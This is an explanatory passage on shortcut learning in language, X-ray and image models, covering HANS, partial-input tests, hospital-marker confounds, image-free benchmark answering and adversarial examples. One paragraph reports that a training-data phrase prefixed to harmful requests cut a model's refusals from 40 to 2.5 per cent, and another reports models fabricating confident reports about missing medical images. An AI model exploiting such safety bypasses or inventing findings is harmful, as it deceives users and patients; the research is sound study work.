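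### Whether newer models still do this

BERT and the other models above are long out of date. Current language models train on far more text and can perform the task from a written instruction, without training on MultiNLI. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o this way in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*. It scored 82 per cent on HANS and 91 per cent on MultiNLI. Their BERT models averaged 52 per cent on HANS, barely above guessing, because they labelled 94.7 per cent of the examples as entailments. On HANS, GPT-4o did better than the online workers in the original study but worse than the linguists. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

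This supports the reply that scale and varied data remove many of the old shortcuts, since a shortcut is less useful to a model that has seen many sentences in which it fails. The older experiments also support it. BERT, with its extensive pretraining, did better than two of the three other networks on every kind of HANS example where the shortcuts fail. Adding MultiNLI to the SNLI training data raised the scores of all three networks evaluated on Glockner and colleagues' test.

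Models trained on a narrow dataset can still learn to rely on lexical overlap. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that newly trained BERT models averaged only 9.5 per cent accuracy on the HANS examples where overlap does not indicate entailment. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains the model to avoid them raised this to about 54 per cent, but the result varied widely between runs. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that a modified training method also improved HANS results for LLaMA and Qwen models trained on a small part of MultiNLI, mainly on examples that were not entailments.

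Shared words still seem to help large language models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models usually did better at drawing inferences from metaphors when the two sentences in a pair shared more words. This is only a correlation, because the pairs with less overlap were paraphrases and may have been harder in other ways.

A larger experiment deleted every noun from both sentences. Without its nouns, the sentence about the woman's money becomes "A is not taking for any of her", which is meaningless but still contains the telltale "not". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried this on eight large language models and on older networks. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing each system kept:

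$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{altered}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

Here s is accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing, which is one third when there are three labels. For example, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 87.8 per cent on intact MultiNLI examples. When the nouns were removed, it kept 72 per cent of its advantage over guessing, so it still got between 72 and 73 per cent of the examples right.

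All the systems that answered directly kept between 36 and 72 per cent of their advantage on MultiNLI, but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI. The workers who wrote ANLI's hypotheses had to fool a strong model, and *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that models shown only the hypothesis do poorly on it. Size made little difference. Two OLMo 3 models trained on the same data, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, kept 68 and 70 per cent on MultiNLI.

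Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little sign that the models had simply remembered MultiNLI from their training data, although it has been online for years. They had two other language models write hypotheses for Wikipedia sentences from after 1 September 2026, some in the style of MultiNLI and some without its best-known clues. Volunteers checked the labels. None of the eight tested models could have seen these examples, yet when the researchers removed nouns, all eight kept more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style ones. The difference reversed when the researchers removed short grammatical words such as "not" instead.

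This is another partial-input test, so it has the same limit. It shows that MultiNLI still leaks and that large language models can use the leak when they are given little else. With the sentences intact, the same models may compare the meanings properly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis themselves say that the result is more informative about the benchmark than about the models. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, behaved differently. It kept 43 per cent of its advantage on MultiNLI and 38 per cent on ANLI, though it answered only 400 examples from each task.

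### Sentence patterns as a new shortcut

Large language models can also learn shortcuts from the datasets used to train them to follow instructions. These datasets often phrase all the questions on one subject in a few fixed ways, so a model may associate a grammatical pattern with a subject. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

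In a controlled experiment, they trained OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. For instance, facts about which country a place is in had one pattern, and facts about a work's genre had another. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 94 per cent of the facts correctly in their usual pattern and 40 per cent in a pattern used for another kind of fact. When they replaced key words in the usual pattern with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93 per cent of the time. With random words of the right grammatical type, this fell to 13 per cent, so the nonsense question about Paris exaggerates how much a pattern alone can determine a model's answer.

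The evidence on commercial models is weaker. When Shaib and colleagues used synonyms to reword prompts for judging the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69 per cent on patterns they classed as familiar and 36 per cent on the others. Because they could not check whether GPT-4o had trained on this data, they classed a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. This sorting would produce some of the gap, because a model that fails on a prompt will often fail again after a small change of wording. Llama-4-Maverick showed no gap in the same comparison.

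Such a shortcut could also weaken a model's safety training. Shaib and colleagues gave 1,000 harmful requests to an OLMo-2 model with 7 billion weights, which refused 40 per cent of them. The refusal rate fell to 2.5 per cent when they began each request with a phrase from a set of reasoning exercises, a kind of training data that contains no refusals. A phrase from mathematics exercises instead raised the rate from 40 to 48 per cent, so an unfamiliar opening does not always make a model more compliant.

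## Chest X-ray models that read something other than the disease

Besides the patient's lungs, a chest X-ray shows traces of the machine that took it and of how the technician positioned the patient, along with the labels the hospital puts in the corner. If one hospital has far more sick patients than another, a network can predict disease from these details, much as the language inference models could predict a contradiction from the word "nobody". Researchers have found such shortcuts in networks trained on labelled scans and in classifiers built on pretrained image models. Large multimodal models, which answer questions about images, can score well on X-ray benchmarks without seeing any X-rays.

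### A network that could recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. They trained pneumonia detectors on scans from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana scans for testing.

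Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai scans, but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH scans and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana ones. Most of the Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled them also counted a scan as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

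The table shows each network's AUC on patients it had not trained on.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals did very well on the mixed test set, but within either hospital it did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone. Its advantage came from telling the hospitals apart. The AUC is calculated from pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and in the mixed set about three quarters of those pairs contain one scan from each hospital. A network can get nearly all of these right by scoring every Mount Sinai scan higher than every scan from the other hospital.

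Suppose a rule looks only at the hospital. If a is the share of positive scans that come from Mount Sinai, and b is the share of negative scans that do, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

Here a is about 0.91 and b about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on the mixed test set and measured 0.861. The rule does not use the images, yet it scored higher than the network trained only on NIH scans.

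They then trained a separate network to identify which hospital a scan came from. It was right on 99.95 per cent of the NIH test scans and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai ones. They divided each image into a grid of 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region indicated NIH. The corners were especially strong indicators, because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of 100 NIH scans, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Small differences in image processing or compression may be responsible.

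This shows that the hospital is easy to recognise, but not that the pneumonia detectors used it. Zech and colleagues provided better evidence with an experiment that varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. Each group they assembled had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. When both hospitals had a rate of 5 per cent, the AUC was 0.739 on new scans from the two hospitals and 0.732 on the Indiana scans. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9 per cent and NIH 0.1 per cent, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on Indiana. The size of the fall is uncertain, since Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

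Training and using a network in a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test scans from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent against 32.8). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency scans with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

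### COVID-19 detectors trained on two separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups published networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. COVID-19 scans were scarce, so developers often took them from a public collection on GitHub, where most of the images were cropped from scientific papers. They took scans without COVID-19 from an older collection, such as NIH's. Every difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who studied these detectors, called this "worst-case confounding" in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

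DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated the detectors. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built hundreds of models, because most groups had published instructions for making their models rather than the models themselves. One dataset combined 408 COVID-19 scans from GitHub with 112,120 NIH scans. The other, from the Valencia region of Spain, had 1,596 scans from COVID-19 patients and 96,270 from an earlier collection.

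Detectors trained on the GitHub and NIH scans did very well on held-out scans from the same collections, but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish scans. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to cause fewer problems because it all came from one region. Yet detectors trained on it also did well on held-out Spanish scans and badly on the GitHub and NIH scans.

Simpler models showed the same drop, so the size of the network did not cause it. The researchers also tested whether differences in labelling did. Images in scientific papers probably show clear signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory test, so some of those patients' lungs may have looked normal. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

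To find out what the detectors were using, they first made attribution maps with a method called Expected Gradients. It compares a scan x with many reference scans x′ from patients without COVID-19. For each reference, the method blends x′ gradually into x and measures how much a small change in pixel i would alter the detector's output f along the way. The importance of the pixel is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

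where α runs from 0 (the reference) to 1 (the scan), and 𝔼 is the average over references and blends. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, the corners of the image or the diaphragm.

A saliency map shows which region of a scan mattered, but not which feature of that region. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of network to make scans without COVID-19 look like scans with it, and vice versa. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, so the detectors could have learned real signs of the disease. But the networks also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the scans' borders. The detectors usually assigned an altered scan to the opposite class, so they must have relied on some of the changed features.

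In the most direct test, the researchers edited scans by hand, swapping the left and right markers between a scan with COVID-19 and a scan without it. In the scan without COVID-19, the predicted log-odds of the disease rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect. In the other scan, the log-odds fell by 5.63, more than with any random patch. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the predicted odds about 700-fold. The markers and the shoulders can therefore change a prediction substantially, but each figure comes from a single image and does not show how often this happens.

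DeGrave and colleagues inferred that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of COVID-19, but they did not measure the share directly. Half of the performance disappeared on the other dataset, and some of the rest probably came from cues that both datasets shared, such as the patient's position.

The detectors probably did little harm. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had one model, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

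Developers can also check a dataset for artefacts before they train a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one artefact, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate the scans with COVID-19 from those without, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither, although they could still contain artefacts that nobody has built a detector for.

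### Printed text and a pretrained model

Developers with few labelled scans often start from a network that someone else trained on a much larger collection. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the developers train only a simple classifier on these numbers. One such network, PubMedCLIP, is a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and captions. OpenAI had trained CLIP to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text.

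Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. They again combined NIH scans, none of which showed COVID-19, with the GitHub collection, this time including GitHub's scans of patients without the disease. The test set had 70 scans with COVID-19, all from GitHub, and 70 without, 45 from NIH and 25 from GitHub.

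The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 88.6 per cent. It classified every NIH scan correctly. On the GitHub scans its balanced accuracy was 75.2 per cent, and it wrongly marked 10 of the 25 scans without COVID-19 as positive, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. With so few scans, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 21 and 61 per cent. Over the whole test set the false positive rate was only 14 per cent, and adding more NIH scans would have lowered it further.

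To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues asked why PubMedCLIP gave two scans similar representations. Their method, BiLRP, works backwards from the similarity score and extends the attribution method layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) from single images to pairs.

1. Put two scans, x and x′, through the network to get their representations, Φ(x) and Φ(x′). Multiply each number in one list by the matching number in the other and add up the products. The total is the similarity, and each product is one unit's contribution to it.

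2. Divide each contribution among pairs of units in the layer below, where one unit of each pair belongs to each scan. Pairs that did more to produce the contribution receive more of it:

$$C(p, q) = \sum_{u,\,v} C(u, v) \cdot \frac{m_{pu}\,m_{qv}}{\sum_{r,\,s} m_{ru}\,m_{sv}}$$

Here C is the contribution of a pair, u and v are units in the upper layer, p and q are units in the lower one, and m_pu is the amount that unit p passes up to unit u. The sum in the denominator covers every pair of units r and s in the lower layer.

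3. Repeat this layer by layer until every contribution belongs to a pair of pixels.

4. Add up the pixels in each small patch, discard pairs of patches that contribute almost nothing, and draw lines between the remaining patches of the two scans.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that one unit has the value 4 for the first scan, with 3 from printed text and 1 from the lungs, and the value 5 for the second scan, with 4 from text and 1 from the lungs. The unit adds 4 × 5 = 20 to the similarity between the scans. Of this, 3 × 4 = 12 comes from text in both scans, 1 × 1 = 1 from the lungs in both, and the remaining 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 7 from text in one scan and lungs in the other. Most of the unit's contribution therefore comes from text in both scans.

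On real pairs of COVID-19 scans, the lines connected text and other annotations on one image to those on the other. The classifier inherited this fault, because its output is itself a weighted sum of similarities:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\Phi(x)^\top\Phi(x_i) + \theta$$

In this formula, each x_i is a training scan, α_i is its weight, and θ is a constant. A positive result means COVID-19. Ordinary LRP maps of the classifier showed that it also relied on annotations, mainly in the upper right corner, to rule out the disease. Most of the training scans without COVID-19 came from NIH, and their annotations differed from those on the GitHub scans. GitHub scans of patients without the disease therefore lacked the marks that the classifier associated with a negative result, which would explain why it misclassified so many of them.

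Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the pretraining method, as well as the data, contributes to such faults. Their main evidence comes from ordinary photographs. CLIP's similarity score for two pictures of garbage trucks depended partly on a logo printed in the corner of both. The scores from SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which use the same type of network as CLIP but different training methods, depended on the trucks. When the researchers added a logo to every picture of a truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent, while the accuracy of classifiers built on the other two models barely changed. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought the accuracy with logos back to 85.0 per cent.

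The differences fit how each model is trained. CLIP learns to match images with text, so words printed in an image help it. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two altered crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the picture is often enough for that. When Kauffmann and colleagues used only photographs of fish that also contained people, the accuracy of the classifiers built on these two models fell by 3.6 and 7.5 points.

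This is good evidence that CLIP's representation depends on text, but weaker evidence that the training method is the cause, because CLIP also learned from its own collection of captioned internet images. In the X-ray experiment, the data alone made annotations very useful to the classifier, since every COVID-19 scan came from GitHub. DeGrave and colleagues' detectors had learned to use similar marks from labelled scans, without any captions. Whatever the cause, a fault in a pretrained network can affect every classifier built on it.

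### High scores without the X-ray

Multimodal models accept images and text, and developers compare them on benchmarks of questions about images. Hiding the image is a partial-input test, like hiding the premise in language inference. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tried this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical. They sent the usual questions and instructions but left out the images without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with images.

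This percentage overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70 per cent with the scans and guessed at random without them would still score about 50 per cent, and so "keep" 71 per cent of its accuracy.

A later experiment in the same paper tested models on MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score about 20 per cent. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5 per cent with the images and 43.8 per cent without, so it kept 71 per cent of its accuracy but 57 per cent of its advantage over guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8 per cent with the images and 32.1 per cent without, and kept only a quarter of its advantage. Some questions can clearly be answered without the images, but the two models differed widely in how much they gained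 from this.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model, which had 3 billion weights and could not process images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The comparison doesn't measure who reads X-rays better, since the small model had been trained on this benchmark's questions and the radiologists had not. But it shows that many of the answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions and options. The underlying language model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions.

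Asadi and colleagues use the word "mirage" for a model's description of an image it was never given. They wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist, and the models confidently described the images more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a normal radiology report describing clear lungs. Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of missing medical image, and it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or declined to answer. A patient could therefore receive a diagnosis even if their image fails to upload.

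With the images removed from the test questions, GPT-5.1 answered less accurately when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without this instruction in 23 subjects and worse in 5.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the model more cautious, so it reasons only from what the question states. Without the instruction, the model proceeds as if there were an image and describes one that would fit the question. It may draw on patterns from similar questions in its training data, such as which diagnosis usually goes with a certain wording. Consistent with this explanation, Gemini 3 Pro did better without images when the instructions named the benchmark. However, the researchers did not look inside either model, and the extra instruction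 could have lowered accuracy in some other way. Either way, developers who screen a benchmark by asking a model to guess will miss some of the questions it can answer without the image.

### Whether the models use the images they receive

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues accept this, and some of the best evidence for it comes from a paper critical of the models, *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025). Gu, Fu and colleagues selected 175 questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) benchmark, all of which clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20 per cent. GPT-5 scored 37.7 per cent without the images, so some information had leaked, perhaps because it had seen the questions online. It scored 66.3 per cent with the images, so they helped it more than the leak did. GPT-4o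 scored only 3.4 per cent without the images because it usually refused to answer, which is the safer response.

Some of the clues that let GPT-5 answer without the images were in the wrong options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all of these options with answers from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the images fell to 20 per cent. With the images, it rose to 90.9 per cent, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out.

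They also replaced the images in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent, and Gu and colleagues took this as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. The result also suggests that GPT-5 used the new images. If its answers had not depended on the images, it would still have chosen the old answer 83.3 per cent of the time and could have been right on at most 16.7 per cent of the altered questions. The new image must have changed its answer in at least about a third of cases.

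Benchmarks also vary in how much they depend on their images. Without images, GPT-5 scored 13.3 points lower on the full NEJM benchmark but only 3.7 points lower on a similar one from the medical journal *JAMA*, where many questions describe the case in enough detail to be answered from the text.

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a way to clean existing benchmarks. Every model in a comparison first answers all the questions without images. The researchers then delete each question that any of the models got right, and test the models with images on the rest. The method removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks.

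| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

The lower scores do not measure how well the models interpret images. B-Clean deletes questions that a model got right by luck as well as those that leak their answers. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49 per cent of the questions, and B-Clean would delete them all even if no question leaked its answer. It also keeps questions whose text points to a wrong answer, which probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent on the cleaned MicroVQA, worse than guessing.

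Asadi and colleagues say that the scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. Cleaning changed the ranking of these models little. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, and the other two models swapped places on two of them, where their scores after cleaning were within about two points of each other.

### What held-out scans from the same source can reveal

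Testing on held-out scans from the same source can expose a network that has merely memorised its training images. It can also expose a shortcut if someone recorded where each scan came from and each source includes patients with and without the disease. The PubMedCLIP classifier's fault was visible in its original test set because 25 of the GitHub scans showed no COVID-19. Zech and colleagues could see that their best network had gained nothing within either hospital. Both findings came from scoring each source separately, without new data.

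This check is impossible if all the positive scans come from one source and all the negative ones from another, because a rule that recognises the source then labels every scan the same way as a rule that recognises the disease. Janizek told the Allen School that the usual techniques for reducing a network's reliance on the source also fail in this situation. DeGrave and Janizek therefore told Physics World that every hospital in a study should supply both kinds of scan.

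Separate scores help only with differences that someone has recorded. Zech and colleagues did not know that two departments of one hospital stored their images differently until they inspected the scans by hand. Performance can also vary within one institution for reasons that are harder to identify. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 detector on two patient datasets from the same institution, collected over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on one and 0.67 on the other.

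Testing a network on scans from other hospitals is a harder test, but it doesn't reveal shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or the reverse, at both familiar and new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a detector can use it and still pass the test. Zech and colleagues give an example similar to the asthma rule. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many scans that show a collapsed lung also show a tube. A network that relied on the tube could do well at many hospitals but miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

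## Image changes too small to see

The X-ray detectors that relied on corner markers made mistakes on scans from new sources. An image classifier can also misclassify a test picture it has just classified correctly if someone changes the brightness of the picture's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice.

Let x be an image in the form of a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct label. The classifier f gets the image right, so f(x) = y. An adversarial example is an altered image x + d that satisfies

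$$f(x+d) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad |d_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here d_i is the change to the i-th value and ε is the largest change allowed. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and each usually takes one of 256 levels, so an ε of 1/255 allows a change of one level. Some researchers limit the overall size of d instead. Both limits are proxies for the real requirement that a person would still give the altered picture the same label. Attacks on text and speech need other limits. A written word, for example, can't be changed by a small numerical amount.

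### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were the first to report the effect in deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and the search succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, labelled every photograph in one altered group as an ostrich. The average change across 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness levels.

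Random noise does far less damage than changes chosen to mislead the network. One network correctly labelled 98.5 per cent of unaltered handwritten test digits, but chosen changes with a typical size of about 0.06 cut its accuracy to zero. Random noise roughly 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labelled about half of them correctly.

The altered digits also caused errors in networks that had not been used to make them, although the smallest changes had little effect. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They altered the test digits just enough that one network misclassified all of them, then gave them to a network of the same design trained on the other half. The second network got 5.9 per cent wrong, compared with 2.4 per cent for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the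 changes to 0.1, its error rate rose to 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for noise of that size.

An attacker can use the same change on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed one pattern for each of six networks from 10,000 training photographs. Their program went through the photographs in turn. Whenever the pattern failed to change a photograph's label, the program added the smallest extra change that would do so, then trimmed the pattern to stay within 10 brightness levels. Adding the finished pattern to 50,000 new photographs changed the label of 77.8 per cent of them for the most resistant network and 93.7 per cent for the least. These figures include labels that were already wrong, so the networks' accuracy fell by less.

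A pattern made from only 500 photographs, too few to include one from each of the 1,000 categories, changed one network's labels for more than 30 per cent of new photographs. The patterns also changed between 39 and 74 per cent of the labels on networks they were not made for. Many of the altered photographs were given one of a few labels, perhaps because those categories take up large regions of the space of possible images.

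### How small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Other early explanations relied on the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that the networks are too linear.

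Their argument starts with a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. Changing each input i by d_i changes the output by the sum of w_i d_i, where w_i is the weight on input i. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε lowers the output most by subtracting ε from every input with a positive weight and adding ε to every input with a negative weight. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the output falls by εmn, so the total effect grows with the number of inputs even though each input still changes by only ε.

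Suppose a linear model takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 inputs, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. The output is the log-odds that the picture shows a cat. An attacker changes each input by one brightness level, 1/255.

| How the signs are set | Shift in the output | Effect on a 95% prediction of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Every sign chosen against the model | 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9 | Falls to about 5% |
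| Signs chosen at random | √150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.015 (typical size) | Moves by less than 0.1 points |

Random changes mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, which also limits how far a test score can stray from the true accuracy, puts the chance that random signs shift the output by even 1 at less than one in 10⁹⁰⁰. A test set of any practical size will therefore almost never contain an adversarial example by accident, although one exists within a single brightness level of every picture the model got right with a log-odds below 5.9.

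A neural network is not linear overall. But many networks use units that pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, and as long as the same units stay switched on, such a network behaves exactly like a linear model. Developers favour these units because they make training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the attack on a linear model to work on networks as well. In place of the weights they used the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each input would increase the network's error:

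$$d = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

J is the error that training is meant to reduce, θ is the network's weights, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of J with respect to x. The formula needs only one gradient calculation, like the thousands performed during training, and no long search.

With an ε of 0.25, a single step made a network trained on handwritten digits get 89.4 per cent of the altered test digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. That ε is large, but people can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost pure black and white. Simple linear models did no better. A logistic regression model that got 1.6 per cent of unaltered 3s and 7s wrong got 99 per cent wrong after the change.

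The linear account could also explain why altered images that fool one network often fool others. If different networks learn roughly the same weights from the same task, changing an image in one direction will mislead them all. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. A less linear kind of network agreed with the deep network on only 54.3 per cent of their shared errors.

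However, transfer is less reliable than this suggests. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 pictures by up to 16/255 to mislead one network, ResNet-50, and tried them on seven other standard networks. Repeating the gradient step ten times made ResNet-50 mislabel 99.6 per cent of the pictures, but the other networks mislabelled only 7.5 to 36.5 per cent. A method designed to transfer raised this to between 46.3 and 84.6 per cent. Many of the changes an attacker can find evidently work only on one network.

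A direct test also ruled out the simplest version of the linear account, which predicts that an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region, meaning that the same units are on for both. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that a network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The arithmetic behind the account could still hold, because the gradient can remain a useful guide across several regions if the slope changes little from one to the next.

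Other researchers have proposed a geometric explanation. In a space with very many dimensions, most points in any large region lie near its edge, so a small step can take almost any image across the boundary between two labels. But *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that this explains why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why a single gradient step can find them.

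### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Random sampling misses these failures, which is why researchers measure robust accuracy. For N test images, it is

$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ \min_{|d_i| \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_k + d) = y_k\right]$$

The bracket with the 1 in front equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts as a failure if even one change makes the classifier wrong. When ε is zero, the formula gives ordinary test accuracy.

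Nobody can try every possible change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper limit on the network's accuracy under the worst possible changes, and a better attack can only lower it. *RobustBench*, a public comparison of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a tutorial in which one network scored 58 per cent on 50 images under a simple attack and 52 per cent under a stronger one.

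Many early defences looked successful because they disrupted the gradients that most attacks follow. A defence that makes the gradient zero, random or misleading stops these attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Its new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. RobustBench now generally excludes defences whose gradients are zero, whose predictions involve randomness, or which run an optimisation each time they classify an image.

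The main method that has held up is adversarial training. At each step, the training program first searches for a change that increases the network's error on an image, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered image its correct label. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise the worst-case error:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|d_i| \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x + d, y)\right]$$

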